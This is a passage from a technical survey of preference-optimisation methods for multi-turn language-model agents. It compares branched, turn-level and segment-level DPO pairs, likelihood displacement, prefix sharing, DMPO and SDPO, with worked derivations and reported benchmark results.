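Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that masking the code interpreter's output from the loss improved accuracy. Their Gemma model scored 83.9% on GSM8K with the mask and 81.7% without it. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the scores were 51.2% and 48.9%.

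### One faulty turn in eight

Suppose a guest asks an assistant to move her hotel stay to the following weekend. In turns 1 to 5, the assistant finds the reservation and settles the dates, the room and the cancellation terms. At turn 6, it cancels the old reservation before checking that the hotel has a room on the new dates. At turn 7, it searches and finds the hotel full. At turn 8, it apologizes and suggests another hotel, and the guest leaves. Only turn 6 is faulty, since turns 7 and 8 are sensible once the reservation is gone.

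| Pair | Rejected turns that the loss pushes down | Share of them that is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation pair from scratch | 1 to 8 | 1/8 |
| Branch at turn 6, trained to the end | 6 to 8 | 1/3 |
| Turn pair at turn 6 | 6 | 1 |

The first two shares are smaller when measured in tokens. If the cancellation is a 20-token tool call and the other turns average 60 tokens, the faulty turn makes up 5% of the penalized tokens in the pair from scratch and 14% in the branch.

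The pair from scratch penalizes five good opening turns. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem in mathematics, where rejecting a whole solution also penalizes the correct steps before the error. An earlier method, Step-DPO, therefore trained only on the first wrong step. Training also raises the probability of the chosen conversation's opening turns, which are probably similar to the rejected ones, and this offsets part of the penalty.

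In *Drowning in Routine*, Pernot and Retault (2026) worked out what remains after this offsetting when reinforcement learning gives every turn of a run the same credit. They call a turn routine if the distribution of outcomes is the same whatever the model does there. Routine turns' contributions to the gradient average out to zero over many runs, but add noise in any single run. If a fraction $\rho$ of the turns matters, crediting each turn separately improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor that grows as $1/\sqrt{\rho}$. In an artificial environment where they could set $\rho$ exactly, this rule explained 99.9% of the variation over a fifty-fold range. If it carried over to the hotel case, going from one relevant turn in eight to one in three would improve the ratio about 1.6 times.

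The rule is an upper limit because it assumes that the method estimates each turn's value accurately. It also only partly applies to DPO. At the first update, routine turns average out if the same model wrote both sides. If an expert wrote the chosen side, the routine turns differ systematically, and the model also learns the expert's way of asking for a card number.

Training on the branch through to its end gives the opening no learning signal but still penalizes turns 7 and 8. The model then becomes less likely to search for a room and apologize after it has cancelled the reservation. Training should make that situation rarer, but if it still occurs, the model will be worse at recovering.

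A turn pair avoids both problems but leaves out the later turns that make the better turn useful. On the chosen branch, the assistant checks for a room at turn 6 and finds none, asks the guest at turn 7 whether she would rather keep her old dates, and confirms them at turn 8. A model that learns only to check, and then cancels regardless, does no better than before. If the model can already continue correctly after the check, leaving out the later turns does no harm.

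An ablation in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* suggests that the follow-up matters. The method trains agents with three losses at once, and on every benchmark, removing the loss on groups of steps hurt performance more than removing either of the others.

### When the chosen side becomes less likely

Chosen turns can become less probable even though the loss pushes them upwards. The loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected sides, so it also falls when both become less probable and the rejected side drops faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this likelihood displacement, where the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The lost probability has to go to some third response, which is harmless if that response is as good as the chosen one but can be catastrophic if it means the opposite.

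The two sides affect each other because one set of parameters produces both. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and $C$ for the step size times the common weight. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed that one small step on a pair changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\delta\log\pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \delta\log\pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

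The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ is large when changes that make one side more probable also make the other more probable. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. The inner product is then 1.2, so the chosen log-probability falls by $0.2C$ and the rejected one by $2.8C$. The margin grows by $2.6C$, so the loss falls. By this approximation, a pair can lower its own chosen log-probability only if the rejected gradient is longer than the chosen one, which Yuan and colleagues often found.

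The logarithm adds to the imbalance, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. Cutting the rejected probability from 0.10 to 0.05 improves the margin as much as raising the chosen probability from 0.4 to 0.8.

Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers to find out where the probability goes. A language model picks its next token by comparing an internal vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector along the difference between the two stored vectors. Both words are negative answers, so subtracting one vector from the other cancels much of what they share, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes". In the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, while "Yes" became much more probable. Long responses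 and conflicts between training examples can't explain this, because the experiment had neither.

For longer responses, they derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k \mathbf{h}^w_k,\; \sum_k \mathbf{h}^l_k\Big\rangle - \Big\|\sum_k \mathbf{h}^w_k\Big\|^2$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_k$ is the internal vector from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of a response. A higher score means the model's internal representations of the two responses are more similar. Razin and colleagues sorted a large preference dataset by this score and trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs each. The chosen responses lost more probability on higher-scoring subsets and gained probability on the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the losses.

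The main experiment was meant to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labeled them as refusals or not, with refusals preferred. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop.

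### Are branches from one history more exposed?

The refusal experiment used branching with a history of one message. One model wrote both responses to the same request, as happens when a developer resamples a turn. Most of the high-scoring pairs contained two refusals or two non-refusals, while pairs with one of each tended to score lower. Sharing a history therefore isn't enough to make a pair risky. In the Copenhagen booking, asking for the day and guessing it are different kinds of turn. Two wordings of the question about the day, ranked by a judge, are much more like two refusals, and resampling a competent model will often produce such pairs.

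The position of the overlap also matters. Yuan and colleagues used a simplified model to analyse two responses that differ in a single token, assuming that the text after that token is more probable in the chosen response. After one training step, the tokens before the difference keep their probability, and the chosen response's differing token becomes more probable. The identical tokens after it become less probable even in the chosen response, because they start out less probable in the rejected response, which makes the update lowering their probability stronger than the one raising it.

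One experiment tested this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more probable. When both continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen response became less probable, and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

For conversations, this suggests that overlap is harmful only after the branch point. Both versions of the Copenhagen booking later recommend the cheapest flight and ask for a name and card details, in nearly the same words. If the loss covers the rest of the conversation, it includes these turns from both sides with opposite signs. A turn pair leaves them out, but it can have the same problem on a smaller scale, since two flight searches that differ only in the date may repeat the route and price limit after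 it.

The closest evidence comes from multi-turn training on runs sampled from scratch. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained agents to answer questions with a search engine, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several runs per question and gives every token in a run the same credit. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong runs began with a search that found the same documents as a correct run. Training penalized these good searches because the final answers were wrong. The first search lost probability faster than the turn after it, and eventually the models produced random tokens in its place. A DPO pair that branches after the first search would have kept that search out of the loss.

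These results favour branches over pairs built from scratch if the two continuations differ in kind and the loss stops soon after the branch point. Branches that are paraphrases of each other, or that have long and similar endings, are probably more prone to displacement. Razin and colleagues also found that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, so a failed branch that continues for many turns after the error is another warning sign. None of these studies directly compared displacement in branched and unbranched conversations.

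*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) also makes a case for similar pairs. A stronger model makes minimal improvements to a response, and the revised version becomes the chosen side. The paper treats high word overlap as a sign of good data because it isolates what made one response better. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' findings, because their score measures similarity inside the model, not shared words. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that the studies that attribute displacement to similar pairs have measured similarity in different ways.

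### Remedies

The most common remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. In the numerical example above, the chosen response becomes more probable if its gradient gets just over 20% more weight than the rejected one's. DPOP, a 2024 variant, applies such a correction only when the chosen response has become less probable than it was under the reference model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a supervised term largely suppressed the decline, but the study included no run without the term for comparison. In the refusal experiment, a supervised term also prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering by CHES score raised the refusal rate more.

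The correction has drawbacks. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed in theory and in experiments that raising the chosen probability reduces the margin between the chosen and rejected sides. In a conversation, a supervised term also trains the model to imitate every chosen turn after the branch point, including mediocre turns that happened to be on the chosen side.

Deng and colleagues use a narrower correction in their GRPO training. It applies only when a turn as a whole becomes less probable in a run with at least average reward, and only to the tokens that lowered the turn's probability. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 0.480 over seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.350 for plain GRPO at its best before it collapsed. At a twentieth of its usual strength, the correction only delayed the collapse of a 3-billion-parameter model from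 about step 200 to about step 220.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived with other measures of distance from the reference model.

It is less clear whether such changes make models more accurate. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared plain DPO with 19 variants on GSM8K, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five random seeds. DPOP scored 53.6% and plain DPO 49.8%, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Cal-DPO, another variant meant to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely, had an unstable loss.

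Developers can check for the problem before choosing a remedy. During training, they can track the chosen log-probability separately from the margin. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both falling in a small model even as the margin between them grows, which a plot of the margin alone would hide. Before training, developers can compute CHES scores in one pass of the model over the dataset, without gradient steps.

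### Encoding the shared history once

Standard DPO software processes each pair as two separate sequences, the history with the chosen continuation and the history with the rejected one, so the model encodes the shared history twice. The second encoding is redundant because a language model's representation of each token in the history depends only on the text up to that token, which is the same in both sequences.

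In *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, Wang and Hegde (2024) put the history, the chosen continuation and the rejected continuation into one sequence. An attention mask, which sets the earlier tokens the model can attend to at each position, hides the chosen continuation from the rejected one. They number the positions so that both continuations appear to start directly after the history. The log-probabilities are the same as with separate sequences, and training converged equally well.

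If the history has $p$ tokens and each continuation has $c$, the number of tokens to process falls from $2(p+c)$ to $p+2c$. If computing time is proportional to the number of tokens, the speed-up is

$$\frac{2(p+c)}{p+2c}$$

which approaches 2 for a very long history. For the hotel conversation, assume that every turn takes up the same space together with its reply. A branch at turn 6 trained to the end could then run 1.45 times as fast, and a turn pair 1.71 times. A pair from scratch shares only the opening message and gains almost nothing.

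Wang and Hegde measured 1.1 to 1.5 times the usual throughput on six preference datasets, using a machine with eight H100 processors. Capybara, a set of multi-turn chats with a median length of 1,160 tokens, ran 1.42 times as fast. A summarization dataset ran only 1.12 times as fast, even though its prompts were typically 11 times as long as its responses, because its examples were short and fixed overhead took up more of the time. Packing several examples into each sequence reduced that problem and raised the speedup to between 1.3 and 1.6 times on most of the datasets. The method needs an attention routine that accepts custom masks, and the one they used was slower than the best standard routine. The measured speedups already include this slowdown.

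## How much of each branch to compare

After the branch point, the loss can cover one turn on each side, a few turns, or everything up to the end. The two continuations often differ in length, as in the Copenhagen booking, where asking for the day takes an extra turn. Two methods treat this difference as a mathematical obstacle. Shi and colleagues normalize each side for its length, while Ma and colleagues cut both sides to the same number of turns. Under the ordinary penalty, complete conversations need neither step, because their log-ratios telescope at any length. In pairs that stop early, one side may leave the conversation in a much better state than the other, even if both sides are the same length.

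### Penalizing visits instead of turns

The ordinary objective penalizes the model, at each history, for choosing turns differently from the reference model. Direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), the method of Shi and colleagues, instead compares how often the two models reach each combination of a history and a turn. For a conversation of $T$ assistant turns, this frequency, known as the occupancy measure, is

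$$d^{\pi}(h,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{T}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\,P(h_t=h,\,a_t=a\mid\pi)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later turns count for less. The objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two models' occupancy measures, and its solution looks familiar:

$$d^{*}(h,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d_{\text{ref}}(h,a)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(h,a)\Big)$$

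The probabilities now add up to one over all histories and turns together, so there is a single $Z$ instead of one for each history, and every turn's reward contains the same $\beta\log Z$. A longer conversation contains this term more times, so subtracting one conversation's total reward from the other's removes it only if both have the same number of turns. Shi and colleagues therefore assume that preferences depend on a weighted average of the rewards in a conversation, not on their total. The weights add up to one, so each average contains $\beta\log Z$ exactly once, and it cancels.

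To reach the history at turn $t$, the model must first have produced all the earlier turns. The occupancy ratio for turn $t$ therefore contains the log-ratios of every turn up to and including $t$, and an early turn enters the sum many times. Collecting the terms gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\phi(t,T_w)\,\ell^w_t - \beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\phi(t,T_l)\,\ell^l_t\Big), \qquad \phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^{t-1}-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

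With $\gamma=0.5$ and four turns, the weights are 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights approach 1, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, only the first turn counts.

Shi and colleagues concede that the optimum may be unreachable, because each history is the previous one with a turn and a reply added. Suppose the reference model opens by asking for the day or guessing it, with equal probability, and one forced turn follows either choice. The last turn after asking earns a reward of 1, every other turn earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. With almost no discounting, the reference model visits each of the four combinations of history and turn 25% of the time. The formula raises the rewarded turn to 48% and lowers the other three, including asking, to 17% each. No model can match these frequencies, because the turn after asking happens exactly as often as asking does.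 Shi and colleagues call DMPO a good approximation that is exact in many cases, but it generally isn't exact when rewards arrive only at the end of a task, as they do here.

They also argue that the new penalty reduces compounding errors by steering the model back to situations the expert has been in after it strays. That is possible for a robot that can return to an earlier position. In a conversation, every history after a mistake contains the mistake, so the model can't get back to one of the expert's histories.

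### What DMPO gained over DPO

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO in 2024 on WebShop (a simulated shopping site), ScienceWorld (text-based science experiments) and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In each pair, the chosen side was an expert run and the rejected side came from a model already fine-tuned on expert runs. That model tended to repeat actions or produce meaningless words. The noisy setting used these defective runs as the rejected side, and the clean setting filtered them out.

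In the noisy setting, DMPO beat plain DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two 7-billion-parameter models, mostly by small margins. The Llama-2 model's average reward on WebShop was 0.666 with DMPO and 0.641 with DPO. On ALFWorld tasks similar to those in training, DPO scored higher, at 0.474 to DMPO's 0.433. In the clean setting, the comparison was with ETO, the method from *Trial and Error*, which applies the plain summed loss to whole conversations. DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop and ETO scored 0.698. On ScienceWorld, DMPO scored 0.724 to ETO's 0.685 on familiar kinds of task, and 0.617 to 0.611 on unfamiliar ones.

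Cleaning the rejected side helped more than changing the loss did. DMPO's scores were 5.2% higher in the clean setting than in the noisy one on WebShop and 11.3% higher on ScienceWorld. On WebShop, both models did best with a small $\gamma$ in the noisy setting and a larger one in the clean setting. This is consistent with DMPO's weighting, in which a small $\gamma$ gives little weight to the later turns of a defective run. Because the best $\gamma$ varies with the data, DMPO has an extra parameter to tune, and Shi and colleagues tried ten values for it.

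They also split the noisy rejected runs on ScienceWorld into three equal-sized groups by length. DPO's performance fell quickly as the rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's held up. They credit length normalization, but the discount probably contributes more. With $\gamma=0.5$, the weights add up to 1.7 on a 4-turn side and 2.0 on a 20-turn side, compared with 4 and 20 in plain DPO. With $\gamma=0.99$, the totals are 2.5 and 10.2, so most of the dependence on length returns despite the normalization.

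### Cutting out the segment that mattered

Ma and colleagues use SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. GPT-4o rates how far a character achieves its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the relationship develops, from −5 to 5. In one scenario, Isabelle wants to persuade Amara to go camping, but Amara would rather stay in the city. Isabelle presses for a campsite close to town, then settles for a hotel near a park, and GPT-4o gives her a goal score of 2.

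Segment-level direct preference optimization (SDPO) resamples each dialogue with a goal score below 7 from the turn that GPT-4o marks as faulty. In this example, that turn is Isabelle's insistence on a nearby campsite. The best of the five new dialogues has a goal score of 6. In it, Isabelle accepts the park and suggests trying a single easy night of camping later. From this dialogue, GPT-4o selects a segment that starts at the branch point and leaves out the closing pleasantries. The loss is the plain sum of log-ratios over the agent's turns in this segment and in an equally long one from the failed dialogue.

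The resulting dataset has 1,019 pairs. In 89% of them, the segments are three messages long, with two assistant turns and the other character's reply between them. Ma and colleagues count that reply in the segment's length. Three of the researchers checked GPT-4o's choices in 40 pairs. On average, they judged its choice of faulty turn correct in 27.3 pairs, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2. The results for its choice of segment were similar.

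They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model that they had first fine-tuned on dialogues generated by GPT-4-turbo. The table gives the model's scores in conversations with a copy of itself and with GPT-4o.

| Preference training | What the loss covers | Goal / relationship, with itself | Goal / relationship, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.81 / 3.05 | 7.53 / 2.78 |
| Fine-tuning on SDPO's chosen dialogues | Chosen side only | 7.76 / 3.05 | 7.65 / 2.88 |
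| DPO | First turn of SDPO's pairs | 7.95 / 3.28 | 7.80 / 2.97 |
| ETO | Whole conversations, chosen side sampled from scratch | 8.29 / 3.39 | 8.02 / 3.03 |
| DMPO | The same pairs as ETO | 8.28 / 3.37 | 8.00 / 2.98 |
| SDPO | Equal segments from the branch point | 8.56 / 3.69 | 8.13 / 3.16 |

SDPO also came first with a Mistral model and on SOTOPIA's hardest scenarios. ETO and DMPO used the same data and scored almost the same, so DMPO's removal of the partition function made no visible difference here. The best evidence for longer pairs is the comparison between DPO and SDPO, because they branched at the same points. Ma and colleagues tracked probabilities during training and found that DPO on the first turn barely changed the probability gap between chosen and rejected turns after it, while SDPO widened the gap over the whole segment. At least in this setting, single-turn pairs thus taught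 the agent a better first turn but not how to continue from it.

SDPO outperformed ETO even though the chosen dialogues in its pairs were slightly worse. Ma and colleagues report that after five attempts, the best dialogue sampled from scratch, as in ETO, had an average goal score of 8.78, compared with 8.62 for the best one sampled from the branch point, as in SDPO. The SDPO agent also talked more, averaging 10.8 turns of about 50 words each, compared with 9.6 turns of 39 words before preference training. SDPO still outperformed the other multi-turn methods when the researchers ended dialogues after the agent's tenth turn.

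All these figures come from a single test run. GPT-4o also located the errors, selected the segments, played one of the partners and rated the results. An agent trained on its selections could learn to produce what GPT-4o in particular rates highly, although Ma and colleagues focus on goal and relationship scores because GPT-4o's ratings on these agree closely with people's.

They also varied which model the agent talked to in its training dialogues. When tested with GPT-4o, an agent trained only on conversations with a copy of itself scored 7.96 for achieving its goal, slightly more than the 7.88 for an agent trained on conversations with GPT-4o. Training on both sets gave 8.13, but the combined set was also larger, so the gain may not be due to variety alone.

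In another variant, GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen continuations instead of the agent, with a copy of the agent still as the partner. These dialogues scored higher than the agent's own, but the agent trained on them did worse, scoring 8.11 instead of 8.42 in conversation with itself and 7.90 instead of 7.96 with GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues suggest this may be because the chosen segments were much less probable than the rejected ones during training.

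### Where the equal weights come from

Ma and colleagues adopt DMPO's objective but object to its derivation. They say that it counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and once in the sum of rewards, and that nothing justifies the length normalization.

The first objection seems mistaken. The discount cancels in the ratio of two occupancy measures, so it isn't counted twice. The expected reward under a discounted occupancy measure is a discounted total, and Shi and colleagues assume labels that follow the same discounting. The second objection is fair, because normalization amounts to assuming that a judge compares average rewards per turn, and Shi and colleagues give no reason why a judge would.

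SDPO's own argument is that two segments of equal length contain $\beta\log Z$ equally often, so it cancels without normalization. This is correct for the objective it starts from. However, the loss that Ma and colleagues derive from it gives every turn the same weight, and that doesn't follow. Their formula for the reward at turn $t$ contains an occupancy ratio, which includes the log-ratios of all earlier turns. For a segment of $n$ assistant turns starting at the branch point $b$, the rewards add up to

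$$\beta\sum_{t=b}^{b+n-1}\;\sum_{k=b}^{t}\ell_k \;=\; \beta\sum_{k=b}^{b+n-1}(b+n-k)\,\ell_k$$

plus terms that are the same on both sides. Three turns get weights of 3, 2 and 1, not 1, 1 and 1. (The occupancy formula as printed in both papers leaves out the probability of the current turn. Taken literally, it would give 2, 1 and 0.)

SDPO argues in its appendix that every combination of history and turn should get equal weight in the sum of rewards. This doesn't supply the missing step. The first turn's log-ratio is part of every later reward, so equal weights on the rewards produce unequal weights on the log-ratios. SDPO also inherits DMPO's problem that the optimum may be unreachable.

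According to the appendix, SDPO's loss is identical to ETO's when the two sides have the same number of turns. That loss, the plain sum, follows from the ordinary penalty if the conversations are complete.

### What a truncated segment leaves behind

Most of SDPO's segments aren't complete conversations. In 845 of the 1,019 pairs, the method dropped at least two messages after the segment. When the loss covers only turns $b$ to $c$ on one side, the telescoping sum stops early:

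$$\beta\sum_{t=b}^{c}\ell^*_t \;=\; Q(h_c,a_c) - V(h_b) - \sum_{t=b}^{c-1}\varepsilon_t$$

Subtracting one side from the other cancels $V(h_b)$, the value of the shared history. This leaves the reply noise within the segment and $Q(h_c,a_c)$, the value of the last turn covered, which replaces the outcome beyond the cut. The number of turns doesn't appear in the formula, and $c$ may differ between the sides. If $c$ is the last turn of the conversation, $Q$ is the outcome, as in a whole-conversation pair. If $c=b$, the formula reduces to the value comparison for a turn pair.

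The label of a truncated pair should therefore reflect how promising each side's position is at the cut. In the small version of the booking with $\beta=1$, suppose the assistant asks for the day and then gives up in one run, and guesses in another. Both runs end with an outcome of 0, so the complete conversations correctly have equal summed log-ratios of −0.95. If the loss stops after turn 3, the log-ratios are 0.48 for asking and −0.95 for guessing. The difference of 1.43 is how much more valuable asking was as a turn, even though the assistant gave up afterwards. Labelling by outcome would make the pair a tie, while the correct label would favour asking 81% of the time. The two segments are equally long, but that does not correct the error.

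*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. Adding up the rewards within each clip favours the first, since only the second car has lost any points. A conversation cut too early can mislead in the same way. After turn 4 of the Copenhagen booking, the user has happily accepted a flight, but she later notices that it leaves on the wrong day.

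Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences in a grid-world task better than the sum of rewards within each clip. For predictable environments, they define regret as the value at the start minus both the rewards collected and the value at the end. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* points out that the starting value drops out when two clips begin in the same state, as the two sides of a branched pair do. The end value drops out only if both clips run to the end of the task. Because regret includes this end value, a judge who compares by regret can label truncated segments of any length.

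SDPO doesn't estimate the value of the conversation at the end of each segment. It takes the chosen segment from the dialogue with the higher final score, so the label includes the effects of turns that the loss leaves out. GPT-4o's selection of the segment partly makes up for this. If the segment contains what made the difference, the better position at its end should carry through to the final score. GPT-4o doesn't select the rejected segment, which the method only cuts to the same length. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rejected segment may include faultless turns or miss some of the errors.

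*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* deals with end values more directly. It divides an expert run into groups of actions, for example by having GPT-4o mark out subtasks. From the history before each group, the reference model then writes an alternative with the same number of actions. The method estimates each group's value by running the reference model several times from the end of the group and averaging the final outcomes. It uses these estimates to filter pairs and to schedule training, which begins with short groups whose values differ clearly and gradually adds longer groups and closer comparisons. The paper requires equal lengths to make the comparison fair, not to cancel a partition function. Equal lengths can also be unfair, though, if the weaker reference model needs more actions for the same subtask, and only the rollouts show whether it could still have finished.

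### Why three against one collapses

Ma and colleagues support their theory by training on segments of different lengths. They count all messages in a segment's length, and the table also lists the number of assistant turns that the loss covers.

| Rejected and chosen length, in messages | Assistant turns, rejected and chosen | Goal, with itself | Goal, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
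| 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Equal, selected by GPT-4o | Mostly 2 and 2 | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 and 3 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 and 1 | 2 and 1 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 5 and 3 | 3 and 2 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Both to the end | Varies | 8.19 | 7.97 |

After the two collapses, the models could no longer hold a normal conversation. Ma and colleagues attribute the poor results of unequal segments to the part of the partition function that doesn't cancel. In their theory, each surplus turn leaves one $\beta\log Z$ term. This term is a kind of average over rewards and can't exceed the largest reward for a single turn. It is equally large whether the surplus turn is on the chosen or the rejected side, so the theory doesn't explain why training collapses with one surplus rejected turn but not with one surplus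 chosen turn.

A simpler explanation is that an extra rejected turn gives the model an easy way to lower the loss. Suppose the model makes everything it would normally write less probable, lowering the log-ratio of every turn by the same amount $\delta$. With two rejected turns and one chosen turn, the rejected sum falls by $2\delta$ and the chosen sum by $\delta$, so the margin grows by $\delta$ even though the model has learned nothing about which side is better. Log-probabilities have no lower limit, so the model can keep doing this, and as its usual sentences become improbable, it starts to write something else. The same shortcut exists with three rejected turns and two chosen ones, but with equal numbers, a uniform shift leaves the margin unchanged.

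A surplus chosen turn instead rewards the model for making that turn more probable, but a log-probability can't rise above zero, so the model soon has little to gain. Supervised fine-tuning also makes chosen turns more probable. Consistent with this reading, training on one rejected message and three chosen ones gave scores of 7.77 and 7.68, close to the 7.76 and 7.65 from fine-tuning on the chosen dialogues alone.

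When both branches run to the end, the chosen side is probably longer in some pairs and the rejected side in others. No uniform shift then helps in every pair, which would explain why training remained stable. The earlier gradient analysis supports this explanation, since an additional rejected turn tends to make the rejected gradient larger, which can pull the chosen side down as well. A dataset with equal numbers of pairs with three chosen turns and one rejected turn, and pairs with the reverse, would help to separate the explanations, because the uncancelled $\beta\log Z$ would remain in every pair while the shortcut would mostly disappear.

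The table also gives some reason to doubt that branching alone helps. The branched pairs that ran to the end scored 8.19 and 7.97, slightly less than ETO's pairs from scratch, which scored 8.29 and 8.02 with the same loss. In these experiments, SDPO's advantage came from stopping after a few turns. Letting GPT-4o choose the length also beat a fixed length of three, even though it chose three in 89% of cases. That difference could be chance, since there was only one test run.

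### Averaging instead of cutting

Averaging log-ratios instead of adding them also keeps surplus text from driving the loss. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a small language model, divides each response's summed log-ratio by its number of tokens. It argues that with sums, the margin grows with the number of tokens, so the reward gap between responses of different lengths partly reflects length instead of quality. The report sets $\beta$ to 5, which gives each token in a 50-token response the same weight as a $\beta$ of 0.1 in the ordinary loss.

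Such a large $\beta$ makes up for length normalization, which *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) describes as effectively reducing $\beta$. Adding normalization to the paper's own version of DPO, which weights tokens by the attention they receive, markedly lowered scores on two chat benchmarks.

For conversations, averaging has a further cost. With predictable replies, the summed log-ratio of a complete side, times $\beta$, is $u(\tau)-V(h_1)$. Dividing by the number of turns gives

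$$\frac{u(\tau^w)-V(h_1)}{T_w} - \frac{u(\tau^l)-V(h_1)}{T_l}$$

for the difference between the sides. If the lengths differ, $V(h_1)$ no longer cancels. With a starting value of 0.6, it contributes −0.2 on a 3-turn side and −0.1 on a 6-turn side. Under the ordinary penalty, then, length normalization creates the kind of leftover term that Shi and colleagues introduced it to remove. It may still be a useful safeguard against the shortcut, but the telescoping argument no longer supports the loss.

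### How long a segment should be

Some faults exist only across several turns. *DynSess* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) gives the example of a role-playing agent that ends every message to a distressed user with a question. Each message seems attentive, but the conversation is mechanical. The paper therefore compares segments of ten exchanges. Two models from a pool of five continue the same history with a simulated user, and a judge scores both continuations. The better one becomes the chosen side of the pair and the other becomes the rejected side. The chosen continuation is then added to the history for the next round. Five rounds produce a 50-turn dialogue.

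In a blind evaluation, human raters gave a 32-billion-parameter model trained on these segments an average of 3.37, compared with 3.22 for turn-level DPO. Both started from a checkpoint that scored 3.32, so training on segments raised the score by only 0.05, while training on turn pairs lowered it by 0.10 and made the model worse especially at staying in character. Longer segments might not have helped, because the judge's agreement with people peaked at about ten turns and declined slightly in very long sessions. The label also covers only what happens within the ten exchanges, so a segment that entertains the user can win even if it leaves the story hard to continue.

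Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, make the end value part of the label. They assume that a judge compares the reward collected during each segment plus an estimate of the value of its last action, with an error of at most $\nu$. Their method isn't a form of DPO. It converts the judge's win rates into score differences and uses them in a policy gradient, so the segments needn't share a starting point. Their analysis of length is still relevant. If the judge can view $N$ steps in total and each segment has $L$ steps, the error in estimating the model's performance is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

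$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\,\log(2/\delta)}{N}} \;+\; \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Longer segments mean fewer comparisons for the same viewing time, which increases the first term, but they also put the uncertain end value further in the future, where discounting shrinks it. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\nu=1$, $\delta=0.1$ and 100,000 steps, the bound is 1.05 for single steps, 0.35 for segments of 30 steps and 0.55 for segments of 100.

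In a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the viewing budget, as predicted. Assmus and colleagues also trained a language model to write less toxic text by comparing individual sentences instead of whole continuations. Their method consistently outperformed an online version of DPO. When they lengthened the continuations from 64 to 256 tokens, their method reached low toxicity sooner, while DPO took longer.

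Neither experiment involved a conversation, and the trade-off changes when success counts the same however late it comes. Without discounting, $\gamma^{L-1}$ is 1 at every length, so a longer segment reduces the judge's error about the end value only if the later position is easier to judge. In the Copenhagen booking, the position becomes easier to judge at turn 6, when the user sees the date.

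## Choosing where to branch

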